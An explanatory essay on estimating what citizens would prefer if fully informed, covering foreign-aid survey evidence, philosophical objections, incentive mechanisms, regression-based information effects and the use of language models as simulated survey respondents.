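# Using AI to estimate what citizens would prefer if fully informed

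## What an informed preference is and how one might be estimated

An informed preference is what a person would prefer if they had the relevant information and were otherwise the same. Most people know little about politics, and their preferences might change if they knew more. Political scientists have tried to estimate informed preferences since at least the 1990s, both for voters choosing a president and for whole publics answering survey questions. In the last few years, researchers have begun to use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to do this. They can prompt a model to answer as a citizen who has just read a briefing, or to judge which policy would serve that citizen best. Both methods are much cheaper than gathering and teaching real people.

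For example, foreign aid takes up about 1% of the US federal budget, but *Budgetary Illusions* (Goldberg and Woodworth, 2026) reports, from several decades of surveys, that Americans typically put it at 20% to 25%. In the paper's statistical model of how people's guesses relate to their views on the spending, 63% of those who put aid at 60% of the budget say the country spends too much on it, compared with 36% of those who put it at 1%.

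KFF (2025), a health policy research organisation, tested something close to what the whole public would say if everyone knew how much the US spends on foreign aid. It polled 1,322 adults in February 2025. Only 11% put aid at about 1% of the federal budget or less, and 58% said the US had been spending too much on it. After KFF told everyone that aid was about 1% of the budget, the share who said the US had been spending too much fell to 34%.

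The two figures for informed opinion, 36% and 34%, are close, though this may be partly luck. KFF asked the same people twice, while Goldberg and Woodworth compared different people and adjusted only for the year of the survey, so those who guess low may also differ in education or ideology.

The information effect is the difference between the preferences people report and their estimated informed preferences. In KFF's poll, it is 24 percentage points for the public as a whole. The term also applies to one person, and individual effects can cancel out across the public. If learning a fact moves a million people towards a policy and another million away from it, the public's information effect is zero even though two million people changed their minds.

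### What counts as informed

In *The Impact of Information Effects*, Althaus (2003) traces the concept to dissatisfaction with two older views of people's interests. Marx and Edmund Burke thought that interests were objective, so an observer could identify them regardless of what the people concerned said. Rousseau and, on some readings, the early utilitarians thought that people's interests were inseparable from their expressed wishes. Much of the rationale for referendums and opinion polls comes from this second view. Informed preferences fall between these views because people still judge their own interests, but with better information. Althaus quotes the political theorist Jane Mansbridge, who in 1983 defined interests as "the preferences that people would have if their information were perfect". For her, perfect information included the hindsight people would gain from living through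 the consequences of each option before choosing.

Nobody can meet that standard, so every actual estimate relies on much less than perfect information. KFF, for example, supplied one number. The choice of which information to provide matters a good deal. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, Gilens (2001) used surveys and randomised experiments to show that specific facts, such as whether the crime rate is rising or how much of the budget goes to aid, change people's political judgements. He also found that measures of general political knowledge do not adequately capture this effect. For example, someone may know who holds which office and still think that a quarter of the budget goes to aid.

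Information can affect a preference in different ways. The simplest is by correcting a belief about a fact, such as the share of the budget spent on foreign aid. It can also correct a belief about what a policy will do. In KFF's poll, 47% of adults (67% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats) thought that getting rid of USAID, the US aid agency, was likely to reduce the federal deficit significantly. KFF points out that it would not, because aid is such a small part of the budget. That error is easy to correct, but experts disagree about what many other policies would do, so there is no agreed answer to give people.

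Information can also change values, for instance how much an American cares about people in other countries. The definition of an informed preference holds the person otherwise the same, which suggests that their values should not change, but this is hard to arrange in practice. A briefing that describes a famine conveys facts, and it may also change what the reader cares about. Living through the consequences of each option, as Mansbridge imagines, almost certainly would. Disagreement that remains after people learn the facts is hard to interpret for the same reason. Goldberg and Woodworth report that in 2025, 62% of the Republicans who had first said "too much" still said so after learning the true figure, compared with 34% of the Democrats who had. They take this as a sign that political identity increasingly shapes how people update their views. The survey answers are also consistent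 with many of these Republicans never having objected to the size of the aid budget, and thinking that the money should stay at home even if it is only 1%.

### Whether ignorance matters in the aggregate

Political knowledge is low. In the 1992 American National Election Studies, a large academic survey, nearly nine in ten respondents could identify Dan Quayle as vice president, but only a quarter could identify Tom Foley as Speaker of the House. 57% knew that the Republicans were the more conservative party. Althaus notes in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* that on some of the questions about party positions, respondents did about as well as they would have by guessing at random.

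Many political scientists have argued that this does little harm, for two reasons. The first is that voters use cues, such as an endorsement from a group they trust, that can substitute for reading the bill. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed Californians who faced five complicated ballot measures on insurance reform and found that badly informed voters who had a certain kind of widely available shortcut voted much like relatively well-informed ones.

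The other reason is that individual mistakes, if they are random, should offset one another when opinions are aggregated across a large sample, leaving the public's real preference visible. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argued in 1992 that collective opinion is stable and rational in this way even though individual opinions are erratic. The Condorcet jury theorem is an older, mathematical version of the argument. If 10,001 voters each have a 51% chance of picking the better option and err independently, the majority will pick it about 98% of the time.

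The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. If each voter's chance of being right falls to 49%, say because everyone has seen the same misleading advertisement, the majority is right only about 2% of the time, and even less often in larger electorates. In *The Irrational Electorate*, Bartels objects to applying the theorem to elections because errors do not cancel when millions of people misread the same fact. Foreign aid looks like a clear case, since 86% of adults in KFF's poll erred in the same direction, by guessing too high.

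Even random errors can distort the total if some groups know more than others. Suppose the public consists of two equal groups. With full information, everyone in the first would support a policy and everyone in the second would oppose it, so informed support would be 50%. Now suppose that 90% of the first group and 40% of the second know enough to give their informed answer, and that the rest answer at random. The first group then reports 95% support and the second 30%, so the poll shows 62.5% in favour. It overstates support because random answers hide more of the second group's opposition than of the first group's support. Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, found that low and uneven knowledge often causes surveys to misrepresent the mix of voices in a society.

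Voters may not be able to tell a good cue from a bad one. Bartels's example is Gerald Ford, who in 1976 tried to eat a tamale without removing the husk. The political scientist Samuel Popkin thought that Mexican-American voters could reasonably hold this against him. Bartels replies that nobody knows whether Ford was less sensitive to their concerns than his rival Ronald Reagan. For the presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, Bartels estimated that the popular vote differed by an average of three percentage points from what a fully informed electorate would have produced, usually to the benefit of incumbents. That figure relies on a modelled estimate of informed preferences, so its accuracy depends on the model.

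Lupia and Bartels can both be right, because a ballot measure with well-known backers gives voters a usable cue, while a question about the size of the aid budget apparently does not. The gap between a public's reported and informed preferences therefore varies by question and has to be estimated for each one.

### Four ways to make the estimate

The crudest method is to drop every respondent who lacks the relevant knowledge and use the answers of the rest. In KFF's poll this would leave roughly 145 people, with a margin of error of about ten points either way, judging by the margins KFF gives for party subgroups. A bigger survey would reduce that error, but the remaining respondents would still not resemble the public, which is the more obvious weakness. College graduates typically put aid at 10% to 15% of the budget and everyone else at 23% to 25%, so the filter keeps too many graduates.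 Filters of this kind also tend to remove lower-income citizens and minorities. Reweighting the remaining respondents by education and income helps somewhat, but a person may know the size of the aid budget because they already care about aid, and demographic weights can't correct for that.

Researchers can instead inform real people and ask them again. KFF gave respondents one sentence of information. A deliberative poll is more thorough. It surveys a representative sample before and after participants read balanced briefings, question experts and talk in small groups. The advantage of informing real people is that the answers come from those whose preferences are being estimated. But the organisers choose the material, deliberative polls are expensive, and people who are corrected just before they are asked the same question again may guess which answer the interviewer expects.

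A third option is to estimate informed preferences from an ordinary survey. The analyst estimates how opinions vary with knowledge among people who are alike in other measured respects, such as income and party, and then predicts what each respondent would say with a top score on the knowledge questions. Althaus and Bartels both used versions of this method. Nobody drops out of the sample, but the analyst has to assume that uninformed people, once informed, would think like the informed people who match them in those measured respects.

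The newest method uses a language model to make the estimate. In *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), Fulay, Zhu and colleagues had four models vote on behalf of 100 invented Americans on 15 policies, each worded in two opposite ways. They report that all their experiments cost about $500. Such studies are cheap because no people are surveyed, but for the same reason their results need checking against something else. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that, because the voters were invented, they could not check whether the predictions matched how real people would vote or served their interests.

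### What the model is told

A simulated citizen is a language model told to answer as a person with a given profile. The profile may come from a real survey respondent. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) built profiles of 526 registered voters who had attended a deliberative event in 2019, using 13 attributes of each voter, including party, age, race, education, income and state. Fulay and colleagues had GPT-4o write biographies instead. One describes Carlos Ramirez, a 29-year-old Democrat who manages people at a technology firm, lives with his brother in San Diego and plays in a local soccer league.

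The instruction that goes with the profile can be simple. The template in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) tells the model that it is a survey respondent, lists its characteristics, and instructs it to answer strictly from that person's point of view. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers and found three common formats for assigning the role: telling the model "You are a Hispanic woman", asking it to think of one, or writing out an interview in which she has already stated her gender and ethnicity. They also found that the interview format and the use of a name like "Ms. Garcia" in place of an explicit label reduced stereotyping and brought answers closer to the real group's opinions.

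Then the researcher has to decide what to ask about this person. Fulay and colleagues distinguish two requests, and borrow the names from an old debate about elected representatives. A delegate does what the constituents would do. A trustee does what seems best for them, which was Burke's view of the job in 1774. In a delegate prediction, the model says how the person would actually vote; one of the prompts is simply "How would this person vote on the given issue?" In a trustee prediction, the model judges which choice would serve the person's interests. It scores the benefit to them of a Yes and of a No from 0 to 100, in the short term and in the long term, and a formula combines the scores:

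$$U = \alpha\, u_{\text{short}} + (1-\alpha)\, u_{\text{long}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on the short term, and the vote goes to whichever option has the higher $U$. (Another version scores six five-year periods and discounts the later ones.)

The two requests can give opposite answers for the same person. One of the invented voters, Margaret Thompson, is a staunch Republican in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren. As her delegate, GPT-4o predicted that she would vote No on a government pension for everyone over 65, because she believes in self-reliance. As her trustee, it scored Yes at 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, and No at 50 and 40, so the trustee votes Yes whatever the weight. For Maria, another Republican, who cares for elderly parents, a Claude model acting as trustee scored Yes on universal healthcare at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long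 term, and No at 75 and 50. The trustee votes Yes if $\alpha$, the weight on the short term, is below one half and No if it is above. The researcher picks $\alpha$, and nothing in Maria's biography determines it.

Neither kind of prediction estimates an informed preference. The delegate prediction includes any mistakes the person currently makes. The trustee prediction can override the person's values as well as their mistakes. For example, GPT-4o's reasoning for Margaret's Yes covered her income and medical costs but left out her view of what government should do. A fully informed Margaret might know exactly what the pension would be worth to her and still vote No.

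Wali and Tayyab's procedure comes closer to the definition. They asked each simulated citizen a set of questions, gave it balanced briefing material on the policies, and asked the same questions again without showing the model its earlier answers. They stress that this requires a different ability from ordinary opinion prediction. A model can report what Republicans think about immigration by recalling what Republicans have said, but to predict how a Republican's view would change after reading arguments from both sides, it has to represent how such a person takes in new information. A model that does well at the first task may fail badly at the second.

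## Arguments over whether informed preferences exist and can be known

An influential view in philosophy, the full-information account of a person's good, defines what is good for someone as what they would want if fully informed. Critics doubt that anyone could be fully informed, or that a fully informed person would give only one answer. If they are right, some of the informed preferences that researchers try to estimate may not exist. Economists have studied whether an organiser with a lot of money could get people to work out and report their informed preferences.

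### From informed wants to a person's good

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces how philosophers moved away from the simplest account of a person's good, that something is good for them if they want it. Someone may want a strong drug only because they don't know its long-term effects, so it seems better to count what they would want if they knew. They would also have to know about the alternatives and be able to understand the information. For some choices they might need experience too, since a person can read everything about two films and still not know which they would enjoy. In 1979, Richard Brandt turned the idea into a procedure he called "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable moment. On his account, the desires that survive this are the rational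 ones.

Informed desires do not obviously have more authority than the desires people actually have. The philosopher David Enoch compares informing desires to changing the battery in a watch, which makes sense only because there is a correct time for the watch to show. If a person's desires determine what is good for them, there is no independent answer for the desires to get right, and so no clear reason to improve them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that an uninformed desire is often not for the real option. A woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible, wants the marriage she imagines and not the one she would get. This reply also works for politics. A voter who wants to close USAID because they think it would sharply reduce the deficit wants a saving that closing it would not produce.

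Inferring what is good for me from what I would want if informed requires a further assumption, because people can knowingly want things that do them no good. Sobel notes that defenders of these accounts have traditionally allowed for this, to leave room for informed self-sacrifice, but have struggled to say which informed desires bear on a person's own good. An American who learns the true cost of foreign aid and supports it for the sake of people abroad has an informed preference that may have nothing to do with their own welfare. That support can count as it stands in an estimate of informed preferences, but a trustee prediction also requires a judgment about the voter's own welfare.

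### Why the informed self gives advice

In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton imagines a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill abroad and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a version of him with complete knowledge of his body and circumstances and no faults in reasoning, knows that Lonnie needs clear fluids. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want if Lonnie-Plus were about to be in Lonnie's position, rather than what Lonnie-Plus himself wants to drink.

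This is because a fully informed person has different needs. Lonnie would benefit from a good deal more information, but Lonnie-Plus has no use for it. In a LessWrong post on theories of this type, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film and should look up the showing times. Their fully informed self already knows the times, so doesn't want to look them up.

Some policies raise the same problem. Suppose a survey asks whether lenders should have to print plain warnings on loan contracts. Borrowers who understood every contract perfectly would not need the warnings, and might oppose them because of the cost. The same people might favour the warnings if they expected to go back to knowing what they know now. A method that predicts how a perfectly informed public would answer, and counts those answers as votes, can therefore go wrong on policies that are useful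 because people are uninformed, such as food labels and cooling-off periods. Most policies are not like this, but researchers should state whether they are estimating what people would want if they stayed fully informed or if they expected to return to their current knowledge.

Defining a person's good by their informed self's advice also creates a circularity. Shemmer points out that an informed self who wants leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self might just be perverse. His advice shows what is good for the actual person only if he has some goodwill towards that person. But goodwill means wanting what is good for the person, which is what the account was meant to define. A language model acting as trustee faces the same problem, so it must already have some standard of benefit.

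### Whether a person has one informed self

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the whole approach unworkable, and Connie Rosati published a similar attack in 1995. Both argued that no single point of view can take in all the lives a person might lead. In a review of Rosati's paper, Norlin (1995) illustrates this with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. A normal person must already be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life properly. Someone who could appreciate both would be so changeable that they might have no stable character on which to base a preference. By 2009 Sobel thought informed-desire accounts were the most plausible available, though he still took the objections seriously.

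Sobel considered a way around this, which crazy88 and the co-author describe. The person lives each life in turn, with their memory wiped in between, and gets all the memories back at the end. But remembering a life from a very different outlook may be nothing like living it, and the process might drive the person mad. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. Norlin's point is fair, but it doesn't help anyone estimate the adviser's opinion.

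The order in which people learn things can also affect their preferences. A careful ice cream tasting can handle this by having people cleanse their palates and varying the order of the flavours. Sobel gives the first kiss as a case where this fails. Nobody can compare all the first kisses they might have had, because after one, the rest are no longer first kisses. Varying the order across people would reveal the problem but not solve it, since each order produces a somewhat different person, and none of them is obviously the right one to ask.

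Preferences can also depend on the choice itself. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a person who would prefer to be single if they married and to be married if they stayed single. The person knows all this in advance, so there is no ignorance to remove. Sobel's similar "too many voices" objection is that a person's outlook changes over the years, so there is an informed self for each age, and these selves may disagree.

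Finally, the informed self may be too different from the actual person to speak for them. Shemmer gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and wants to spend his days on hard problems, which seems to have little to do with a good life for the labourer. Railton's advice model handles this case, since the informed self can see that the labourer would not enjoy the problems. It works less well when the informed self has had a religious conversion that the facts permitted but did not require, and wants the actual person to convert too.

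Rosati's version concerns what people care about. An adviser who fully grasps how a blunt person hurts her friends must be able to empathise with them, and the blunt person may not care what someone so empathetic wants for her. Rosati was unsure how strong this objection is. Shemmer reports that she allowed that the informed standpoint could have authority as long as it addresses the concerns that led the person to seek it. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu, 1997) defends the account against Rosati by counting people's ideals among their motives. The blunt person may already wish she were kinder, which would make the adviser's outlook less foreign to her, but the defence doesn't help if she lacks that ideal.

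### Being informed about one policy

Most of these objections target accounts that require full information about every possible life. Norlin observes that they do not apply to accounts that require less, such as only what the person is capable of knowing. Political estimates require much less than that. A person can learn the size of the aid budget, for example, without living several lives or becoming a different sort of person.

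Shemmer offers a test for when the modest version is safe. Someone is about to drink a glass of petrol, thinking it is gin. Their informed self can justify advising them not to, because they already want to stay alive and the fact about the glass bears directly on that goal. Now suppose the person has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and their informed self has tried vanilla and prefers it. Shemmer argues that this new liking does not justify advising the actual person to want vanilla, since it serves no goal they already have. He thinks this is a serious fault in an account of well-being, because vanilla could surely be good for them. For estimating a preference about one policy, though, this limit is close to what the definition requires, which is to correct the facts and leave the person's goals alone.

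Many policy questions resemble the petrol case. If someone opposes foreign aid only because they think it takes a quarter of the budget, knowing the true figure helps them pursue a goal they already have. But some policies would change what people want. Suppose a city is considering closing its centre to cars, and residents would come to like whichever arrangement they lived with. Facts about traffic and shop revenue cannot determine which of these future tastes to count. This problem especially affects Mansbridge's definition of interests, which requires hindsight as well as facts.

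In such cases a person may have several informed selves with equal standing. Suppose 47% of a public would back a measure after learning about its costs first and its benefits second, and 55% would back it after learning the same things in the opposite order. An honest estimate is 47% to 55%, unless someone decides which order to use. Averaging the two figures to 51% is also a decision, and it would present a narrow majority when majority support depends on the order. The range shows decision-makers that information alone does not settle whether most people would be in favour.

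crazy88 and the co-author suggest letting the informed selves settle it among themselves. They were discussing coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to guide advanced AI by what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Their idea, inspired by Nick Bostrom, is to simulate versions of a person who have developed along different paths, and to let these versions vote and trade as a parliament. This gives a single answer, but somebody has to choose the members. They acknowledge that a badly chosen parliament could be full of people whom their lives had driven mad.

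They also distinguish between defining a person's good and estimating what people value. A definition has to give a plausible answer in every case, so one impossible comparison may be enough to refute it. A method of estimation can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong or gives no answer. By that standard, the objections are a good reason to distrust estimates about whole ways of life, but a fairly weak reason to distrust an estimate of what people would think of the aid budget if they knew its size.

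### Paying people to find out what they want

Even if everyone has a definite informed preference, people may not bother to work it out. Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, study this problem mathematically. Each person $i$ in a sample has a value $v_i$ for a product or policy, between a minimum $v_L$ and a maximum $v_H$. People initially do not know their own values, but they can learn more at a cost, and everyone has some affordable way to discover their value exactly. Values may depend partly on a hidden fact that affects everybody, such as how well the product works. The organiser knows neither the distribution of values nor the costs of learning, but can recruit as many people and spend as much money as necessary. The model assumes that each person has a single $v_i$ to discover, so it does not address the objections of Rosati and Sobel.

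The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) mechanism is a standard way to find out what people would pay for something. Each person states a value, the organiser draws a random price, and the person buys at that price if it is no higher than the value they stated. People do best by answering honestly, because the stated value affects whether they buy but not what they pay. But an honest answer is only their best guess, and they may have no reason to improve it.

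Errors in people's guesses can also be correlated, so that they don't average out. In one of the paper's examples, half the people have a value of 0 and half a value of 1, so the true average is 1/2. Everyone gets a free clue, which either shows each person's true value or shows 1 to everybody, and nobody knows which. People who see a 0 know that their value is 0, and people who see a 1 sensibly report 2/3. The average report is therefore about 1/3 in the first case and 2/3 in the second. A larger sample does not bring it any closer to 1/2, and the organiser would do better to guess without running the survey.

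Camara and colleagues' remedy is to add a bet on the survey's result:

1. The organiser announces the rules, and people learn as much or as little as they like.
2. Each person predicts the average value that the others will report.
3. Each person states their own value under the BDM mechanism.
4. The organiser pays people according to the accuracy of their predictions, using a formula that makes honest predictions pay best, and takes the average stated value as the estimate.

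Rewarding people for predicting others can lead them to learn about themselves. In the example, someone whose clue shows a 1 wants to know which state they are in, because the average report will be near 1/3 or near 2/3, depending on the state. If they investigate and find that their own value is 0, the clue was false and they must be in the second state. A large enough reward makes investigating worth the effort. As more people investigate, the average report moves towards 1/2 in both states, which leaves less to predict. People stop investigating when the remaining difference is too small to justify the effort.

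The general argument runs the same way. Call the gap between a person's true value and their reported value their error, $\epsilon_i$. As with votes, only errors that people share distort the average of a large sample. If a person's error were correlated with the average report, discovering their own value would reveal the error and so improve their prediction. They would then earn more by learning, so in equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing what they do, the correlation must be small. Camara and colleagues show that

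$$\left|\mathrm{Cov}(\epsilon_i,\ \text{average report})\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{(v_H - v_L)^3\,\bar c}{\lambda}}$$

where $\bar c$ is the most it could cost to acquire all the affordable information and $\lambda$ scales the reward. Quadrupling the reward halves the bound. People can remain quite wrong about their own values, as long as their mistakes do not line up.

Theorem 1 shows that, as the sample and the rewards grow without limit, at least one equilibrium gives an estimate of the population's average value that is as good as if everyone had known their value and reported it truthfully. In every equilibrium, the estimate is at least as good as the best guess of someone who knew the participants' initial beliefs but asked them nothing.

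An example shows that these two guarantees differ. Suppose each person's value is the sum of a shared part, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a personal part, equally likely to be −1 or +1. If everyone else learns their value, the average report will equal the shared part. A person's own value helps predict that average, so they learn too. If nobody else learns, the others all report 1/2 whatever their values are, so learning is a waste of money. The estimate is then 1/2, although the true average is 0 or 1. Camara and colleagues find that the bad outcome disappears in this example if people know from the start whether they like the product and have to learn only how much.

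### Averages, shares and votes

Theorem 2 concerns statistics that depend on how values are spread around the average, such as the quantity demanded at a fixed price. For these statistics, no mechanism can guarantee even the weaker standard in every equilibrium, however much the organiser spends.

To see why, imagine two publics. In one, half the people would gain 3 from a policy and half would lose 1. In the other, everyone would gain 1. People know which public they belong to, but those in the divided one do not know which half they are in. Everybody in both publics therefore expects to gain 1, and if finding out more is hard enough, nobody does. Betting does not help, because people cannot infer from their own value what others will report. The organiser could ask people to describe their public and punish anyone who disagrees with the rest, but they might all agree on the wrong description.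 The two publics can therefore send in the same answers.

Camara and colleagues discuss consumer demand here and do not mention opinion polls. But the share of people who would support a policy if informed is the share whose value is above zero, which is the quantity demanded at a price of zero, so Theorem 2 seems to apply to it. In the example, informed support is 50% in one public and 100% in the other, while the average value is 1 in both. If everyone cares equally strongly, so that each value is either −1 or 1, the average does determine the share, and an average of 0.2 means 60% support. Real publics are rarely like that, and most political estimates report a share.

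The theorem concerns only organisers who reward people for learning and cannot simply teach them. KFF did not have to persuade anyone to look up the aid budget, and a deliberative poll supplies much of the information itself. The theorem does not directly cover statistical or language models either, but the example suggests a warning for both. Uninformed answers alone are not enough to tell whether a public would stay united or split once informed, so an estimate also needs something else, such as answers from better-informed respondents or assumptions about who would gain.

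Theorem 3 gives a more positive result for collective choices. It concerns a committee, drawn at random from the population, that decides whether to adopt a policy. Ordinary majority voting gives members little reason to study the policy, since one vote rarely changes the outcome and most of the benefit of an informed vote goes to other people. Camara and colleagues show that a mechanism exists that selects the option with the higher average value in at least one equilibrium, and in every equilibrium does at least as well as choosing the option that looked better beforehand.

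In general, their mechanism involves something close to buying votes, which they acknowledge would be unacceptable in many settings. A simpler version works if everyone cares equally strongly and people learn either everything or nothing about their own value. Members predict the vote share, then vote, and the organiser pays them for accurate predictions. There is also a small chance that one randomly chosen member's vote decides the matter. Betting encourages sincere voting here too, because a member whose own value is related to the vote share has a reason to discover that value, and no reason to vote against it once they know it.

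An informed majority would not always choose the option with the higher average value. If 40% of people would gain 3 from a policy and 60% would lose 1, the average gain is 0.6, so the mechanism in Theorem 3 is designed to adopt the policy even though most informed people would vote against it. Predicting an informed vote requires knowing the share of people who would favor each option, which is harder to elicit than the average value. All three theorems also concern very large samples, and the two positive ones rely on rewards with no upper limit. Camara and colleagues leave to future work testing the mechanisms on real people and finding out how they perform with small samples and tight budgets.

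## Estimates computed from opinion surveys

In the 1990s, Bartels, Althaus, and the political scientists Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter estimated informed preferences by comparing the answers that well-informed and badly informed Americans gave in ordinary opinion surveys. Their results suggest that more knowledge would change many people's opinions and, less often, the majority view. Other researchers doubt that knowledge causes the difference between the two groups' answers.

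### How the calculation works

The details vary, but the method has four steps:

1. Measure how much each respondent knows and put the result on a scale from 0 to 1. Most researchers count correct answers to a quiz, with questions such as which party controls each house of Congress. Bartels used the interviewer's rating of how well informed the respondent seemed.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts people's preferences from their knowledge, their demographic traits and the interactions between the two. The interactions allow for the possibility that knowledge pushes different groups in different directions.
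3. Set everyone's knowledge to the maximum, leave their other traits alone, and calculate a new prediction for each person.
4. Average the new predictions and compare the result with what people actually said.

For a yes-or-no question, the model is usually a logistic regression. Suppose person $i$ has knowledge $k_i$ and a list of traits $x_i$, such as age, income and region. The model gives the probability that this person would support the policy with any level of knowledge $k$:

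$$p_i(k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha\, +\, \beta k\, +\, \gamma \cdot x_i\, +\, \delta \cdot k x_i)}}$$

The S-shaped curve keeps every prediction between 0 and 1. The numbers in $\gamma$ describe how support varies with people's traits when they know nothing. $\beta$ describes how support changes with knowledge in a reference group, and $\delta$ describes how that change differs for people with other traits. After estimating these numbers from the survey, the analyst calculates

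$$\text{information effect} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,p_i(1) - p_i(k_i)\,\big]$$

In a logistic regression, the average of the current predictions $p_i(k_i)$ equals the share of respondents who said they support the policy. The information effect is therefore just estimated informed support minus reported support. (Bartels used a probit model, which has a slightly different curve.)

Here is an invented example with two groups of voters. It uses straight lines in place of the curve to keep the arithmetic simple.

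| | Share of voters | Knowledge now | Support now | Change per unit of knowledge | Support at knowledge 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 0.4 | 40% | +25 points | 55% |
| Group B | 40% | 0.7 | 60% | −10 points | 57% |
| Everyone | 100% | | 48% | | 55.8% |

Group A has 0.6 units of knowledge to gain, so its support rises by 15 points. Group B has 0.3 units to gain, and its support falls by 3 points. The information effect for the whole public is 7.8 points, enough to turn a minority into a majority.

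The example also shows why the model needs the demographic traits. Group B knows more than Group A and is 20 points more favourable. An analyst who ignored group membership would probably attribute much of that gap to knowledge, and would expect more knowledge to raise Group B's support when it would actually lower it.

The predictions are most reliable for groups that already include many well-informed people. If hardly anyone in a group scores near the top on knowledge, the analyst has to extend the curve into a region with almost no data, and the estimate depends heavily on the curve's assumed shape.

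### Estimates for elections and policies

In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), Bartels applied the method to the six US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. On average, full information would have changed a voter's probability of choosing a given candidate by about ten percentage points. Bartels later described voters' actual choices as about halfway between fully informed votes and coin flips.

Many, but not all, of these errors cancelled out. Incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democratic candidates almost two points better. One plausible reason for the incumbents' advantage is that people who pay little attention to politics are reluctant to back a challenger they know nothing about. Ahlstrom-Vij (2022) notes in *The case for modelled democracy* that the actual winner of each of the six elections also wins in Bartels's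 simulation.

Policy opinions seem to move more. Ahlstrom-Vij reports that in the surveys Althaus analysed for his 2003 book, the average information effect was 12.8 points for individuals and 6.5 points for the public as a whole, so about half of the individual movement cancels out. The individual effects were similar across very different topics, from 12.1 points on equality to 14.6 on abortion and 15.7 on taxes and spending. Correcting for information effects changed the collective preference on nearly half of the questions about how government should operate. The averages ignore the direction of the shifts, so sampling error alone would put them somewhat above zero, and the true effects are probably a little smaller.

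The shifts go in both political directions. Althaus's informed public was less conservative than the real one on social issues, equal rights and the environment, but more conservative on morality and the proper limits of government. It was also more dovish on foreign policy, though more willing to get involved abroad.

Where there are more than two parties, information effects have more chance to change results. Ahlstrom-Vij describes several such simulations:

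- **Canada:** André Blais and colleagues simulated six elections with three or four parties and found a likely change of outcome in one.
- **Sweden:** Henrik Oscarsson simulated six elections with eight main parties and found a likely change in two.
- **Denmark:** Kasper Hansen simulated two elections with six main parties. The same coalition would have taken power both times, but the balance of parties within each bloc would have been quite different. In one of the elections, doubling voters' knowledge would have almost doubled the Conservative vote.

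Yosef Bhatti also simulated European Parliament elections in Denmark, Finland and Sweden, and found that support for some parties would have changed by more than ten points.

An information effect can strengthen the way someone already leans. If a person's chance of voting Democratic rises from 60% to 75%, the method counts this as a 15-point effect, even though the person already leaned Democratic. When the model includes abstention, more knowledge mainly raises turnout and makes people more likely to vote the way they already leaned in the US presidential elections from 1992 to 2004. A few people switch sides, but the switches largely cancel out. The extra turnout favours the Democrats in two of the four elections.

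Estimates from the 1990s may not describe the public today. In the American National Election Studies, information effects on immigration, gun laws and adoption by same-sex couples shrank between 2004 and 2016.

### The 2016 EU referendum

The analyst must decide which traits a person would keep after becoming informed. Bartels left out party loyalty because people's knowledge may have shaped it. Althaus held it fixed, along with education, income, religion, occupation and other traits. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that a model that holds nothing fixed would predict the same informed opinion for everybody and so reveal nothing about any particular person. He adds that holding all of a person's attitudes fixed would rule out information effects from the start.

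Ahlstrom-Vij's own calculation shows how much this decision matters. After the 2017 general election, the British Election Study interviewed 2,194 people face to face. It asked how they had voted in the referendum on leaving the EU, and tested their political knowledge with six questions. Ahlstrom-Vij dropped two of the questions because they were too easy to separate informed people from uninformed ones. He calculated each person's score from the other four, giving more weight to the questions that separated them best.

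Of the 1,467 voters with complete answers, 49.4% said they had voted Remain, compared with 48.1% in the referendum itself. Ahlstrom-Vij fitted a logistic regression of their votes on their knowledge scores, demographic traits, party identity and union membership. When he raised everyone to the top score, predicted support for Remain rose to 54.5%. He then repeated the calculation with fewer traits and with more:

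| Traits held fixed | Informed support for Remain | Information effect |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic traits only | 55.7% | 6.3 points |
| Demographic traits, party identity and union membership | 54.5% | 5.1 points |
| All of these and authoritarian attitudes | 51.9% | 2.5 points |

Allowing people to abstain made little difference. Informed support for Remain was 55%, and predicted turnout in the sample rose from 87% to 93%.

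Three questions measured authoritarian attitudes: whether young people lack respect for traditional British values, whether some crimes deserve the death penalty, and whether lawbreakers should get stiffer sentences. Controlling for the answers halved the information effect. Ahlstrom-Vij would prefer to leave them out. He cites the psychologist Karen Stenner's view that people may be born with a tendency towards authoritarianism, but that their environment affects whether it develops. Someone who learned a lot about politics early in life might never have acquired these attitudes, so controlling for them would hide part of knowledge's effect.

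That seems right if the question is how people would vote had they been well informed since their youth. But voters who learn the facts a month before a referendum will still have the attitudes they grew up with, and the estimate of 51.9% is closer to how they would vote. An informed preference is usually defined as what a person would prefer if only their information changed, and that definition fits the second case better.

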